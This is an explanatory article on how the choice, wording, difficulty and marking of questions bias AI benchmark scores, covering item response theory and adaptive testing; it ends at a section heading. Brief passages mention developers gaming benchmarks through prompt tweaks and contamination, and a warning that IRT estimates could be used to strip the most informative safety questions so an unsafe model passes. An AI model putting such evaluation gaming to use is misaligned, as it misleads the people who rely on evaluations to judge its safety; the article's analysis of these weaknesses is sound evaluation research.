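# How a narrow set of questions biases AI benchmark scores, and whether rewording, ambiguous questions and follow-ups reduce the bias

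## What does a benchmark score measure, and how can its questions bias it?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Benchmarks for language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often consist of multiple-choice questions like this one:

> Which planet takes the least time to orbit the Sun?
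> (A) Venus (B) Mars (C) Mercury (D) Earth

An evaluator checks the response against an answer key, which lists C as the correct answer to this question. A model gets one point for answering C and none for any other answer. Its accuracy is its total points divided by the number of questions, so a model with 400 right answers out of 500 scores 80%. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used benchmarks, is scored this way and has four options per question.

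People usually take a benchmark score as evidence about a whole subject, such as science, programming or medical advice, and rarely care about the 500 questions themselves. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes how researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, so that a good score on mathematics problems is treated as an ability to reason mathematically. A benchmark's target domain is the set of questions or tasks that its score is meant to reflect. Coverage is how well the benchmark's questions represent that domain. The planet question could belong to a test of astronomy, school science or general knowledge, and how well it covered the target domain would differ in each case.

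Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, separate two quantities that evaluators often run together. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The institute's announcement, NIST's *New Report*, gives results for 22 frontier models and notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Yet even generalized accuracy reaches only as far as questions *similar to those in the benchmark*, and a target domain may extend well beyond them. A score therefore has three parts:

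benchmark score = score on the target domain + benchmark bias + random error

Random error can raise or lower a score by chance, depending on which questions went into the set and which answers the model happened to give. Benchmark bias is the systematic gap between the benchmark score and the score the model would get on the target domain. This gap remains even when random errors average out.

### Why more questions do not remove bias

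Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random draw from a large unseen population of questions. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of its random error, is then √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the accuracy and *n* is the number of questions. HumanEval, a programming benchmark, has 164 problems, so the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Using four times as many problems would halve the standard error. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. The number of right answers has a standard deviation of 5, so a lead of two is no reason to prefer the second model.

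The formula assumes that questions are independent, but in many benchmarks they are not. MGSM consists of 250 mathematics problems, each in several languages, for 2,500 questions in all. In 2024, Miller calculated the standard error of Anthropic models' scores on MGSM. It was 0.86 points when all 2,500 questions were treated as independent, and 1.62 when the translations of each problem were grouped. The same caution applies to paraphrases, because ten wordings of one question provide much less information than ten different questions.

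Adding more questions in the same mix reduces random error but not bias. *SuperGPQA* (2025) is a benchmark of 26,529 graduate-level questions, 77.2% of them in science, engineering and medicine. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in those disciplines and 70% in all the others, and a reader wants a score that weights the two groups equally. That score would be 80%, but on the benchmark's mix the model scores 0.772 × 90 + 0.228 × 70, or about 85.4%. With 100 questions in that mix, the standard error is about 3.5 points, so the bias of 5.4 points could be mistaken for chance. With all 26,529 questions, the standard error falls to about 0.2 points, but the bias is still 5.4. The same mix might be close to right for someone who cares mainly about science and engineering.

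Tests of AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps, have a related limit. An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well each one's ranking of models would hold up under other tasks and scaffolds. Adding more tasks of the same construction, even infinitely many, would raise this reliability by at most 0.097, because evaluators had tried too few scaffolds. When the aim was to rank models across diverse tasks, spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine different benchmarks raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. These figures measure the stability of rankings rather than bias, but the same limit applies to bias, because extra tasks average out only the errors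 that vary from task to task.

### Coverage, difficulty and wording

The questions themselves can bias a score through their coverage, their difficulty or their wording.

Questions bias a benchmark score when they over-represent some parts of the target domain and neglect others. For example, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reports that safety evaluations deal almost exclusively with English content. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves in other languages.

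Questions that are easier or harder than those in the target domain bias the score. On the foundational questions of *StatEval* (2025), a statistics benchmark, the top models score about 90%, with Gemini-3.1-Pro at 90.8%. These scores are so close that the models are hard to tell apart, and they would overstate how well the models do on harder work.

A benchmark's wording biases its score when a model does better or worse on that wording than on the others people use. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of paraphrase on questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. With the least favourable kind, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost an average of 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.4.

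Such worries are common well outside computer science. A 2025 review by Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre covers about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that are mainly about weaknesses of benchmarks. More than half date from 2023 or later, and the critics come from fields as varied as cybersecurity, linguistics, economics and philosophy. The review sorts their complaints into nine groups. Two of these, narrow scope and weak construct validity (a test's failure to measure what its makers claim), concern coverage. Another, saturation, concerns difficulty, since it occurs when models reach the top of the scale. The gaming group includes wording, because developers can make small changes to prompts and formatting to get a flattering result. It also includes contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data.

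The review sought out criticism of benchmarks and excluded papers that only introduce or apply one. It is therefore good evidence that many fields share the concern, but it can't reliably show how many benchmarks are faulty. One study it cites, by Reuel and colleagues, examined 24 leading language model benchmarks in 2024 and found that no more than ten came with repeated evaluations or a report of statistical significance. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist with a new book on the subject, considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

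Researchers have proposed several changes to the questions, which do not all address the same bias. One is to use a paraphrase set, a group of wordings of one question that keep its meaning and correct answer, to reduce wording bias. Good paraphrases do not change the question's subject or difficulty, so any biases that come from those remain.

An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, each with its own correct answer. Adding such questions on purpose mainly helps correct poor coverage, because people ask chatbots unclear questions, and a benchmark with only clear ones doesn't test whether a model notices ambiguity and handles it. An ambiguous question included by accident is a wording fault, because the answer key marks a reasonable answer wrong. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) lists both ambiguous prompts and wrong labels as defects of benchmark construction.

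A follow-up is a later question or challenge in the same conversation that depends on what came before. Follow-ups also mainly improve coverage. Eriksson and colleagues criticise a "one-time testing logic", in which a single evaluation stands for everything a model can do, while many users talk with a model over several turns. Follow-ups may also help with difficulty, since a challenge can separate two models that gave the same correct first answer. None of these remedies adds a missing subject, so a physics benchmark with paraphrases and follow-ups still tests only physics unless someone also writes questions about other subjects.

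### How evaluators mark the answers

Evaluators mark answers in three common ways, and the choice affects how large a wording effect appears.

One way is to read the model's probabilities. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. The evaluator gives the model the planet question, reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token, and takes the highest as the model's answer. Miller recommends using the correct answer's probability as the score, so a model that gives C a probability of 0.7 earns 0.7 points. This removes the randomness of drawing a single answer. Reading probabilities does not suit models that reason in writing before they answer, and it requires access to the probabilities. Evaluators have that access with open models they run themselves, but *MORABLES* (2025)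 notes that for GPT-4o, OpenAI's interface supplies probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens.

Another way is to have the model write a reply, which a program searches for the option letter or compares with the key. This can give a different result from probability marking, since a reply need not begin with the letter the model ends up choosing. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods on MMLU, where blind guessing yields 25%. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first-token probability and 50.8% by its text answers. Llama2-7b-Chat scored 34.9% and 43.1%, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored almost the same by both methods, at 53.2% and 53.6%. These are small models from an earlier generation, but the results matter for reading older studies. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that first-token marking was more sensitive to the prompt's format than text answers were, and more prone to favour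 particular options whatever their content, so some of the fragility that early studies attributed to models probably came from the marking.

The last is to use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's answers. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), such judges often do automated grading. A judge can mark free-form answers, which makes it useful for ambiguous questions and conversations, where a single letter is seldom an adequate answer. But it also introduces errors. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three judge models rate the safety of 141 responses that Grok 4.1 Fast, GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek Chat v3.1 gave to test prompts. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the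 variance in the average score, and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Most of the responses were plainly safe, and the judges disagreed about a few borderline ones. Ambiguous questions probably produce more borderline cases than most test questions do.

### Rewording, changing the template and asking again

Studies of "prompt sensitivity" cover at least three different experiments. An evaluator can reword the question, change the instruction template (the standard text that surrounds every question), or send the same text again, because a language model may answer it differently the second time.

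| Experiment | What the evaluator does to the planet question | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | Asks which planet needs the least time to go once around the Sun | Template, options, correct answer |
| Template change | Replaces "Reply with one letter" with "End with the letter of your choice" | Question, options, correct answer |
| Repetition | Sends the identical text again | Everything |

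Rewording a question can easily change its difficulty. "Which planet has the shortest year?" has the same correct answer as "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", but it also requires knowing that a planet's year is the time it takes to complete one orbit.

The resulting errors add up differently over a whole benchmark. An odd phrase in one question affects that question, and across hundreds of questions the lucky and unlucky phrases partly cancel. They do not cancel if every question shares the same exam-paper style. A template surrounds all the questions at once, so its effect on the average stays however many there are. Messing's formula for the variance of a score makes this explicit. Leaving out the smaller and mixed terms, it is

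σ²(questions)/*N* + σ²(prompts)/*V* + σ²(judges)/*M*

for *N* questions, *V* versions of the prompt and *M* judges. With one prompt and one judge, *V* and *M* are both 1, and no increase in *N* reduces those terms. Messing's prompt versions keep the benchmark question fixed, so they are template changes in the sense used here.

Repetition error is the easiest to reduce, by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, the model's chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. Asking each question four times halves the variance of the score, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the differences between questions remain. Miller advises against lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is, to avoid these repeats. In a true-or-false version of the example,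 a temperature of zero raises every chance above one half to 1 and lowers every chance below it to 0, which triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4.

Repeating questions also reveals patterns that an average score doesn't show. NIST describes two tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other of logical arguments to check. On the table problems, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their results varied more between questions than they did on the logical arguments.

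*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that an evaluator who tries each wording only once cannot tell the effect of wording from random variation between runs. The two can be similar in size. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), scores from five identical runs differed by 0.2 points for Gemini 3 Flash with a plain prompt and by as much as 1.6 points in other conditions. In Messing's MMLU test, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four versions of the prompt, a spread of 1.4 points. The comparison is rough because the tests are different, but a gap of about a point after one run per wording is weak evidence that the wording caused it.

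Published studies often blur these distinctions. Romanou and colleagues ran each altered prompt only once, so they treat their estimate of prompt sensitivity as an upper limit. Wang includes both prompt formatting and random variation between answers in "prediction noise". Many of the papers cited for the effects of rewording changed something else. Of the eleven earlier works that Romanou and colleagues compared, seven varied the instructions and only two paraphrased the questions.

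## What happens when the questions cover only part of the subject?

The *SuperGPQA* example, in which an unequal mix of disciplines turned 80% into about 85.4%, is one case of a general formula. Divide the target domain into topics and number them *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let *v*ₖ be topic *k*'s share of the benchmark's questions, *w*ₖ its share of the target domain, and *a*ₖ the model's accuracy on it. The benchmark score is the sum of *v*ₖ*a*ₖ over all topics, and the score on the target domain is the sum of *w*ₖ*a*ₖ. The bias that comes from coverage is the difference between them:

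bias = Σ (*v*ₖ − *w*ₖ) × *a*ₖ

Suppose 80% of the questions in a benchmark for legal chatbots are about contracts and 20% are about housing, while users ask about the two equally often. A model correctly answers 90% of the contract questions and 50% of the housing questions.

| Topic | Benchmark share | Target share | Accuracy | Contribution to bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.90 | +0.27 |
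| Housing | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.15 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | +0.12 |

The model scores 0.82 on the benchmark but would score only 0.70 on the questions people ask. With two topics, the bias is the excess share of one topic times the gap in accuracy between them, here 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The bias disappears if the shares are right or the model is equally good at both topics. Because the gap in accuracy differs from model to model, poor coverage can also change rankings. A second model that gets 75% on both topics would score lower than the first on this benchmark, 0.75 to 0.82, but five points higher on the questions people ask.

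This assumes that, within each topic, the benchmark's questions are as difficult and as clearly worded as those in the target domain. If they are not, the model's accuracy on the benchmark's questions in topic *k* is *b*ₖ rather than *a*ₖ, and the total bias gains a second term, Σ *v*ₖ(*b*ₖ − *a*ₖ).

Paraphrasing can change only this second term. If a benchmark has 80 contract questions and 20 housing questions, writing ten wordings of each produces 800 contract items and 200 housing items, so the shares are still 80% and 20%. An evaluator could make the numbers equal by writing forty wordings of each housing question instead of ten. But this only gives the same 20 housing questions more weight, which the evaluator could do without writing any new wordings.

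### Changing the shares

If a benchmark has no questions on a topic, it can't measure the model's accuracy on that topic, so someone has to write new ones. The writers need to know what is missing and must supply an answer key. To add the right number of questions, they also need the target shares. In the legal example, 60 more housing questions would be enough.

Stratified sampling suits an evaluator who has a large pool of questions. The evaluator sorts the pool into topics, called strata, and draws at random from each in proportion to its target share. This requires the target shares and a topic label for every question. If the pool is a full record of the target domain, such as a log of everything users asked, a plain random draw gets the shares right on average, even if no one knows them. Stratifying then only reduces chance variation, and *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation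 through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends it for that reason to people who test computer vision models.

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that questions should be drawn at random. If they are selected any other way, such as by hand, the paper argues, the marked answers alone can't show whether the selection distorted the score or whether a later correction fixed it.

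Reweighting keeps the existing questions but changes how much each topic counts. In the example, the evaluator multiplies each topic's accuracy by its target share and adds the results: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70. The evaluator therefore needs to know each question's topic and each topic's target share. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026), which calculates such scores for models in use, states two further assumptions mathematically. Every kind of question that occurs in use must also occur in the benchmark, and the model must perform equally well on that kind of question in both places.

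Reweighting also makes the score less precise. With 80 contract and 20 housing questions, the standard error rises from about 3.5 points to 5.8, because half the score now depends on only 20 questions. A new sample of 50 questions of each type would give a standard error of 4.1 points.

Often nobody knows the target shares, so the evaluator has to guess. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives weights of 0.40 and 0.30 to two sets of mathematics problems, 0.20 to science questions and 0.10 to a test of truthfulness. It presents these weights as an illustration and also reports how the results change under others, including equal weights. If two models swap ranks under different plausible weights, the benchmark can't show which is better for the purpose.

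### How benchmark makers choose their questions

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed what benchmark makers do. They began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Keyword searches and screening left 445 papers that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and 29 experts coded these.

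Benchmark makers took all their questions from readily available datasets (convenience sampling) in 12.3% of cases, and did so for part of the benchmark in another 27.0%. Only 17.1% used any random sampling, and 7.0% used it exclusively. The most common method, which 55.2% used at least in part, was to map out a space of tasks and deliberately pick items from it. That can give good coverage if the map is good, so the low figure for random sampling doesn't prove that most benchmarks are biased. But only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed.

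One of the review's examples is AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it would do with larger numbers.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

- define the ability in question, including its parts
- keep unrelated skills, such as formatting an answer, from affecting the score
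- choose questions that represent the task
- report the limits of any reused dataset
- check for contamination
- compare models with proper statistics
- analyse the errors models make
- justify the claim that the benchmark is valid

For coverage, they advise random or stratified sampling, and add that a small, well-designed set of questions can be more valid than a large one. They also suggest, as part of coverage, asking questions in several phrasings. That may make a score more robust, but it doesn't change the share of questions on each topic.

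In the review, two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed moderately, scoring 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The review also omits benchmarks that companies released without going through a conference, some of which are widely used.

### Western knowledge in MMLU

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured the skew in MMLU, which covers 57 subjects. At least three people reviewed each of 2,850 questions, 50 from each subject. By majority vote, 28% of the questions required knowledge of a particular culture, region or dialect. Where reviewers named a culture, it was Western in 86.5% of cases. Where they named a region, it was North America in 64.5% of cases and Europe in 20.4%. The proportion in the full benchmark may differ from 28% because MMLU's subjects vary in size, while the sample took the same number of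 questions from each.

These shares might be reasonable for a test of American students' general knowledge, but developers often translate MMLU to test models in other languages. Like paraphrasing, translation doesn't change a question's subject, so a question about US law translated into Swahili still tests knowledge of US law.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the whole sample and on each of its two parts. The culturally sensitive questions produced an average of 5.7 changes of rank per language relative to the whole sample, compared with 3.4 for the remaining questions.

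This is weaker evidence than the count of questions. The remaining questions make up 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them was bound to resemble the overall one. There are only 792 sensitive questions, so chance has more effect on their ranking. The two parts also differ in subject as well as culture. The humanities supply 55.8% of the sensitive questions and 10.1% of the others, while science, technology, engineering and mathematics supply 2.9% and 45.0%. A model that is relatively good at history and philosophy would rise on the sensitive questions whatever it knew about different cultures. The experiment shows that rankings depend on the mix of questions, but not how much of the effect is cultural.

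### Benchmarks compared with what people ask for

To correct a skewed mix of questions, an evaluator needs to decide what share each kind of task should have. Researchers have looked for these shares in employment statistics and in records of what people type to chatbots. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used GPT-5 to match tasks from 43 agent benchmarks to US occupations. Computer and mathematical work dominated the benchmarks, though it accounts for 7.6% of US employment. Management made up 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work 0.3%, even though most of the work in both fields is digital. Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance largely to convenience, because programming tasks are easy to specify and a computer can check the results.

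Whether a benchmark over-represents programming depends on the choice of target domain. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) used data from more than four million prompts to Claude to study the 100 most common tasks, which made up about half of all use. Technical assistance was involved in 65.1% of that use, the most of any kind of help. A benchmark full of programming looks much less skewed when compared with this use than when compared with the workforce. Miller and Tang suspect that the technical share is so high partly because developers send many prompts in the course of one job. If so, developers would make up a smaller share of users than of prompts.

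They also found that 58.9% of the use they studied involved reviewing work, such as checking homework or suggesting improvements to an email. They found no widely used benchmark that tested this, so reweighting could not fill the gap.

Liu, Xie and Jiang (2026), in *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change*, compared the questions in ClimaQA, a climate science benchmark based on textbooks, with about 6,000 climate questions that people had put to chatbots. Atmospheric science's share of the questions was about 63 percentage points larger in ClimaQA than among users. The benchmark had almost nothing on climate policy or the energy transition, which users often asked about. About 60% of its questions were requests for a fact, about 40 percentage points more than among users, who more often wanted advice or help with writing.

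Liu and colleagues measured shares but not accuracy, so the size of the bias is unknown. Under the formula, the skew would add about 6 points to the score of a model that was 10 points better on atmospheric science than on the neglected topics, and nothing to the score of a model that was equally good on all topics.

Using people's real questions as the benchmark would give each topic the right share, but they are usually open-ended, and reference answers are hard to obtain in large numbers. Liu and colleagues suggest instead writing questions from the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose topics closely match what people ask.

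Benchmarks can also be unrepresentative within a single topic. *RealSWE* (2026) compared 718 requests users made to coding assistants with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. The benchmark's statements often included steps for reproducing the fault and details of the user's system, which real users rarely gave. *RealSWE* concludes that benchmarks probably overestimate how well models code in practice. This bias would remain even if a benchmark covered every topic in the right proportion, because it comes from how the questions within each topic are written.

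### Can a few questions stand for a whole concept?

A subject also includes different tasks for the same concept, such as defining it, recognising it, producing an example or repairing a faulty one. Exams usually test only some of these tasks and treat the results as evidence of ability on the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference is sound for people but may not be for models.

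They start from the fact that nobody can test every use of a concept. A haiku, for example, is a poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and there are endless poems that someone could be asked to classify. A student could in principle misunderstand haikus in a huge number of ways, some of which would still give the right answer to every exam question. But people actually go wrong in only a few predictable ways. A student who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will both define haikus incorrectly and write them incorrectly, so one question is enough to expose the mistake.

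Mancoridis and colleagues define a keystone as a minimal set of questions that only a person who correctly understands a concept would answer entirely correctly. A good exam works because it contains keystones. But a set of questions that catches every human misunderstanding may miss one that no human has. A model with such a misunderstanding would pass the exam but fail elsewhere, which they call potemkin understanding. A model that scores 95% on a random sample of exam questions should still score about 95% on another sample from the same exam, but it is doubtful that the score predicts how well the model uses the concept elsewhere.

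"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. It covered 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and treated a correct definition as the "keystone", the answer taken as evidence of understanding. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, generate new ones and edit existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the proportion of these tasks a model got wrong after defining the concept correctly. It averaged 0.40 for both generating and editing, and 0.55 for classifying. The models misclassified only about 27.5% of examples. The classification rate is double that figure because the paper scales it so that guessing, which is right half the time, gives a rate of 1.

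These results fit the coverage formula if uses of a concept take the place of topics. On the concepts they had defined correctly, the models would score 100% on a test of definitions alone, but about 73% on a test that gave equal weight to defining, classifying, generating and editing. The bias would therefore be about 27 points.

A second, automated test began with MMLU questions that a model had answered correctly. The model wrote related questions, answered them, then marked its own answers. The rate of conflict between its marking and the expected results, again doubled, was 0.62. Mancoridis and colleagues call this rate a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own mistakes. It is safer to read the rate as a measure of inconsistency, since a careless slip in one answer would count as a misunderstanding.

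The LessWrong post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that the doubling inflates the numbers and makes the tables confusing. It does say there is value in the paper's measure of how often a model rejects its own examples of a concept. The lack of a human comparison seems a more serious problem. Plenty of students can recite a definition they can't apply, so a definition may be a poor keystone even for people. Mancoridis and colleagues did not test a human control group, and instead present errors they believe no one who understood the concept would make. They did try a stricter keystone that also required several correct classifications, but performance on further examples improved only modestly.

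The models in that study are now old, but *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) reports a similar test on newer ones. It used ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. PotARCin adds five tasks for each rule: write it as a program, judge whether examples follow it, create an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to an input. Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 63% to 89% of the original puzzles, but passed all five added tasks for only 21% to 58% of them. The ranking also changed. Kimi was last on the original puzzles, 9.5 points behind MiniMax, but passed all five added tasks almost twice as often as MiniMax did.

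Part of that drop occurs because passing five tasks is harder than passing one. Beger and colleagues therefore took 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed all five tasks, and compared trying each task once with trying a single task five times. The five different tasks exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, and the repeated task did so in 20.2%. When they excluded the task of creating an example, where results varied most between repeats, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. For this model and these puzzles, asking for different uses of a rule found only slightly more failures than asking for the same use again.

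## How does the choice of easy or hard questions affect the score?

Two benchmarks can cover the same topics in the same proportions and still give a model very different scores if one has harder questions. Difficulty also affects how far apart two models seem to be. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues question leaderboards because they are inconsistent with one another and separate the top models poorly. Their remedy is item response theory (IRT), from psychometrics, the field that designs and analyses tests for people.

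IRT places models and questions on one scale. Each model has an ability, *θ*. Each question has a difficulty, *b*, and a discrimination, *a*, which is how sharply the question separates models just below its difficulty from models just above it. The chance that the model answers the question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty and 0% as it falls below. (On multiple-choice questions even a very weak model sometimes guesses correctly, and a longer version of the formula allows for that.) With *a* = 1, two models of ability 2 and 3 compare as follows:

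| Difficulty of the questions | Model of ability 2 | Model of ability 3 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (easy) | 95% | 98% | 3 |
| 2.5 (well matched) | 38% | 62% | 24 |
| 6 (very hard) | 2% | 5% | 3 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but it is easy to see only in the middle one. The gap also depends on discrimination, *a*. At difficulty 2.5, it grows to 46 points if *a* is 2 and shrinks to 5 if *a* is 0.2. A very low *a* often indicates a faulty question. For example, if the answer key is wrong, strong models lose the point about as often as weak ones.

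The wrong mix of difficulties biases a score just as the wrong mix of topics does. Suppose half the questions in the target domain have difficulty −1 and half have difficulty 2.5, but 90% of the benchmark's questions are the easy kind. The model of ability 2 scores 89.5% on the benchmark but would score 66.5% on the target domain. The model of ability 3 scores 94.6% on the benchmark but would score 80.2% on the target domain. The benchmark overstates the weaker model's score by 23.0 points and the stronger model's by 14.4, which reduces the stronger model's lead from 13.7 points to 5.1.

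Evaluators estimate these abilities and difficulties by giving many models the same questions, recording which answers were right, and having a program find the values of *θ*, *a* and *b* that best fit the results. The calculation assumes that all the answers depend on a single ability. It also assumes that, for a model of a given ability, getting one question right doesn't change its chance of getting another right, which would be false for ten rewordings of the same question.

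Once the questions have their values, the evaluator can estimate a new model's ability from its answers, even if it answered different questions from the other models. With *a* = 1, a score of 60% on questions of difficulty 2.5 implies an ability of about 2.9, while 90% on questions of difficulty −1 implies only about 1.2.

### Choosing questions to suit the model

A question is most useful for measuring models whose ability is close to its difficulty, so it makes sense to give weaker models easier questions. Some computerised exams for people already work this way. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman et al., 2025), from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), applies the idea to language models.

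Fluid Benchmarking uses Fisher information, which measures how much an answer narrows down the estimate of ability. For the formula above, it equals *a*²P(1 − P), which is largest when P is one half. For the model of ability 2, a question of difficulty −1 provides 0.045 units of information and one of difficulty 2.5 provides 0.235. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so it is 0.67 after fifty of the easy questions and 0.29 after fifty of the harder ones.

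Every model starts with the same question. The program estimates the model's ability from its answer, picks the unused question that is most informative at that ability, and repeats this until it has asked a set number of questions. A right answer usually leads to a harder question and a wrong one to an easier one. The final score is the ability estimate rather than the percentage correct, because percentages would mean little when models get different questions.

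Hofmann and colleagues took their question values from the results of 102 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU. They then tested the method on six other models with 2.8 to 65 billion parameters, using copies saved at 61 to 94 points during each model's training. They compared it with two simpler methods that drew questions at random. One scored models by plain accuracy and the other by an IRT estimate of ability.

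| Measure (lower is better) | Questions | Random, accuracy | Random, IRT | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting rank on a related benchmark | 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| | 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| Fluctuation of scores during training | 10 | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| | 500 | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

With 500 questions, almost all the gain in prediction came from IRT scoring rather than from choosing the questions. Choosing them mainly made the scores steadier, but it also reduced the number of mislabelled questions. A random draw of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, while Fluid Benchmarking's selection contained 0.01.

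The method corrects for difficulty only within the range that the original 102 models covered. If none of them solved a question, the program can't measure how much too hard it was, and gives all such questions the same maximum difficulty. A much stronger model would soon reach those questions and get an imprecise score. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend updating the values regularly, and anyone using the method on models from late 2026 would need to update them first.

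The selection rule also doesn't keep the topics in proportion. In an early version, Hofmann and colleagues fitted a single ability to all six benchmarks together. One of the test models, Amber-6.7B, becomes less truthful during training, and its accuracy on the benchmark TruthfulQA falls. But its estimated ability rose, because the program gave most weight to the TruthfulQA questions that followed the general trend. Hofmann and colleagues went back to fitting a separate ability for each benchmark.

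### Questions that call on more than one ability

A question can be hard for reasons unrelated to what its benchmark is supposed to measure. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for such cases with multidimensional IRT, in which a model has several abilities and each question has a separate discrimination for each ability. With two abilities, *a*(*θ* − *b*) usually becomes *a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *d*, where *d* reflects difficulty. If *a*₂ is close to zero, the second ability has almost no effect on whether the model answers that question correctly.

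The data came from 100 open-weight models and more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks, six used to measure reasoning and ten to measure safety. The data did not label the benchmarks by type, but the program found two main abilities, which corresponded to general reasoning and safety. It found the same two each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

Most benchmarks tracked the ability they were meant to measure. MMLU-Pro scores had a correlation of 0.97 with general reasoning, and scores on WildJailbreak, which tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, had an absolute correlation of 0.90 with safety. But scores on BBQ, which tests reliance on social stereotypes and is usually considered a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and an absolute correlation of only 0.06 with safety.

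One BBQ question is about a grandson and a grandfather trying to book an Uber. To answer correctly, a model has to avoid assumptions about age and remember who did what, so a low BBQ score may come partly from weak reasoning, as Ai2 points out. BBQ may still measure stereotyping. Most of the other safety benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests, so the "safety" ability is probably close to a tendency to refuse. A good test of stereotyping might have little to do with that tendency.

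Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, had a correlation of −0.89 with general reasoning. Models score better when they fail to supply this knowledge, so a model can do well by being less capable.

Ai2 also used the estimates to shorten the benchmarks. Keeping only the most informative 10% of questions barely changed which models appeared stronger. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed 192 models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reports predicting performance from only 1–3% of the questions. Ai2 warns that someone could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions and leave a test that an unsafe model would pass.

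A plain average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models by how they would do on unseen questions. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and a different set of benchmarks might have produced different abilities.

### Keeping the questions that models got wrong

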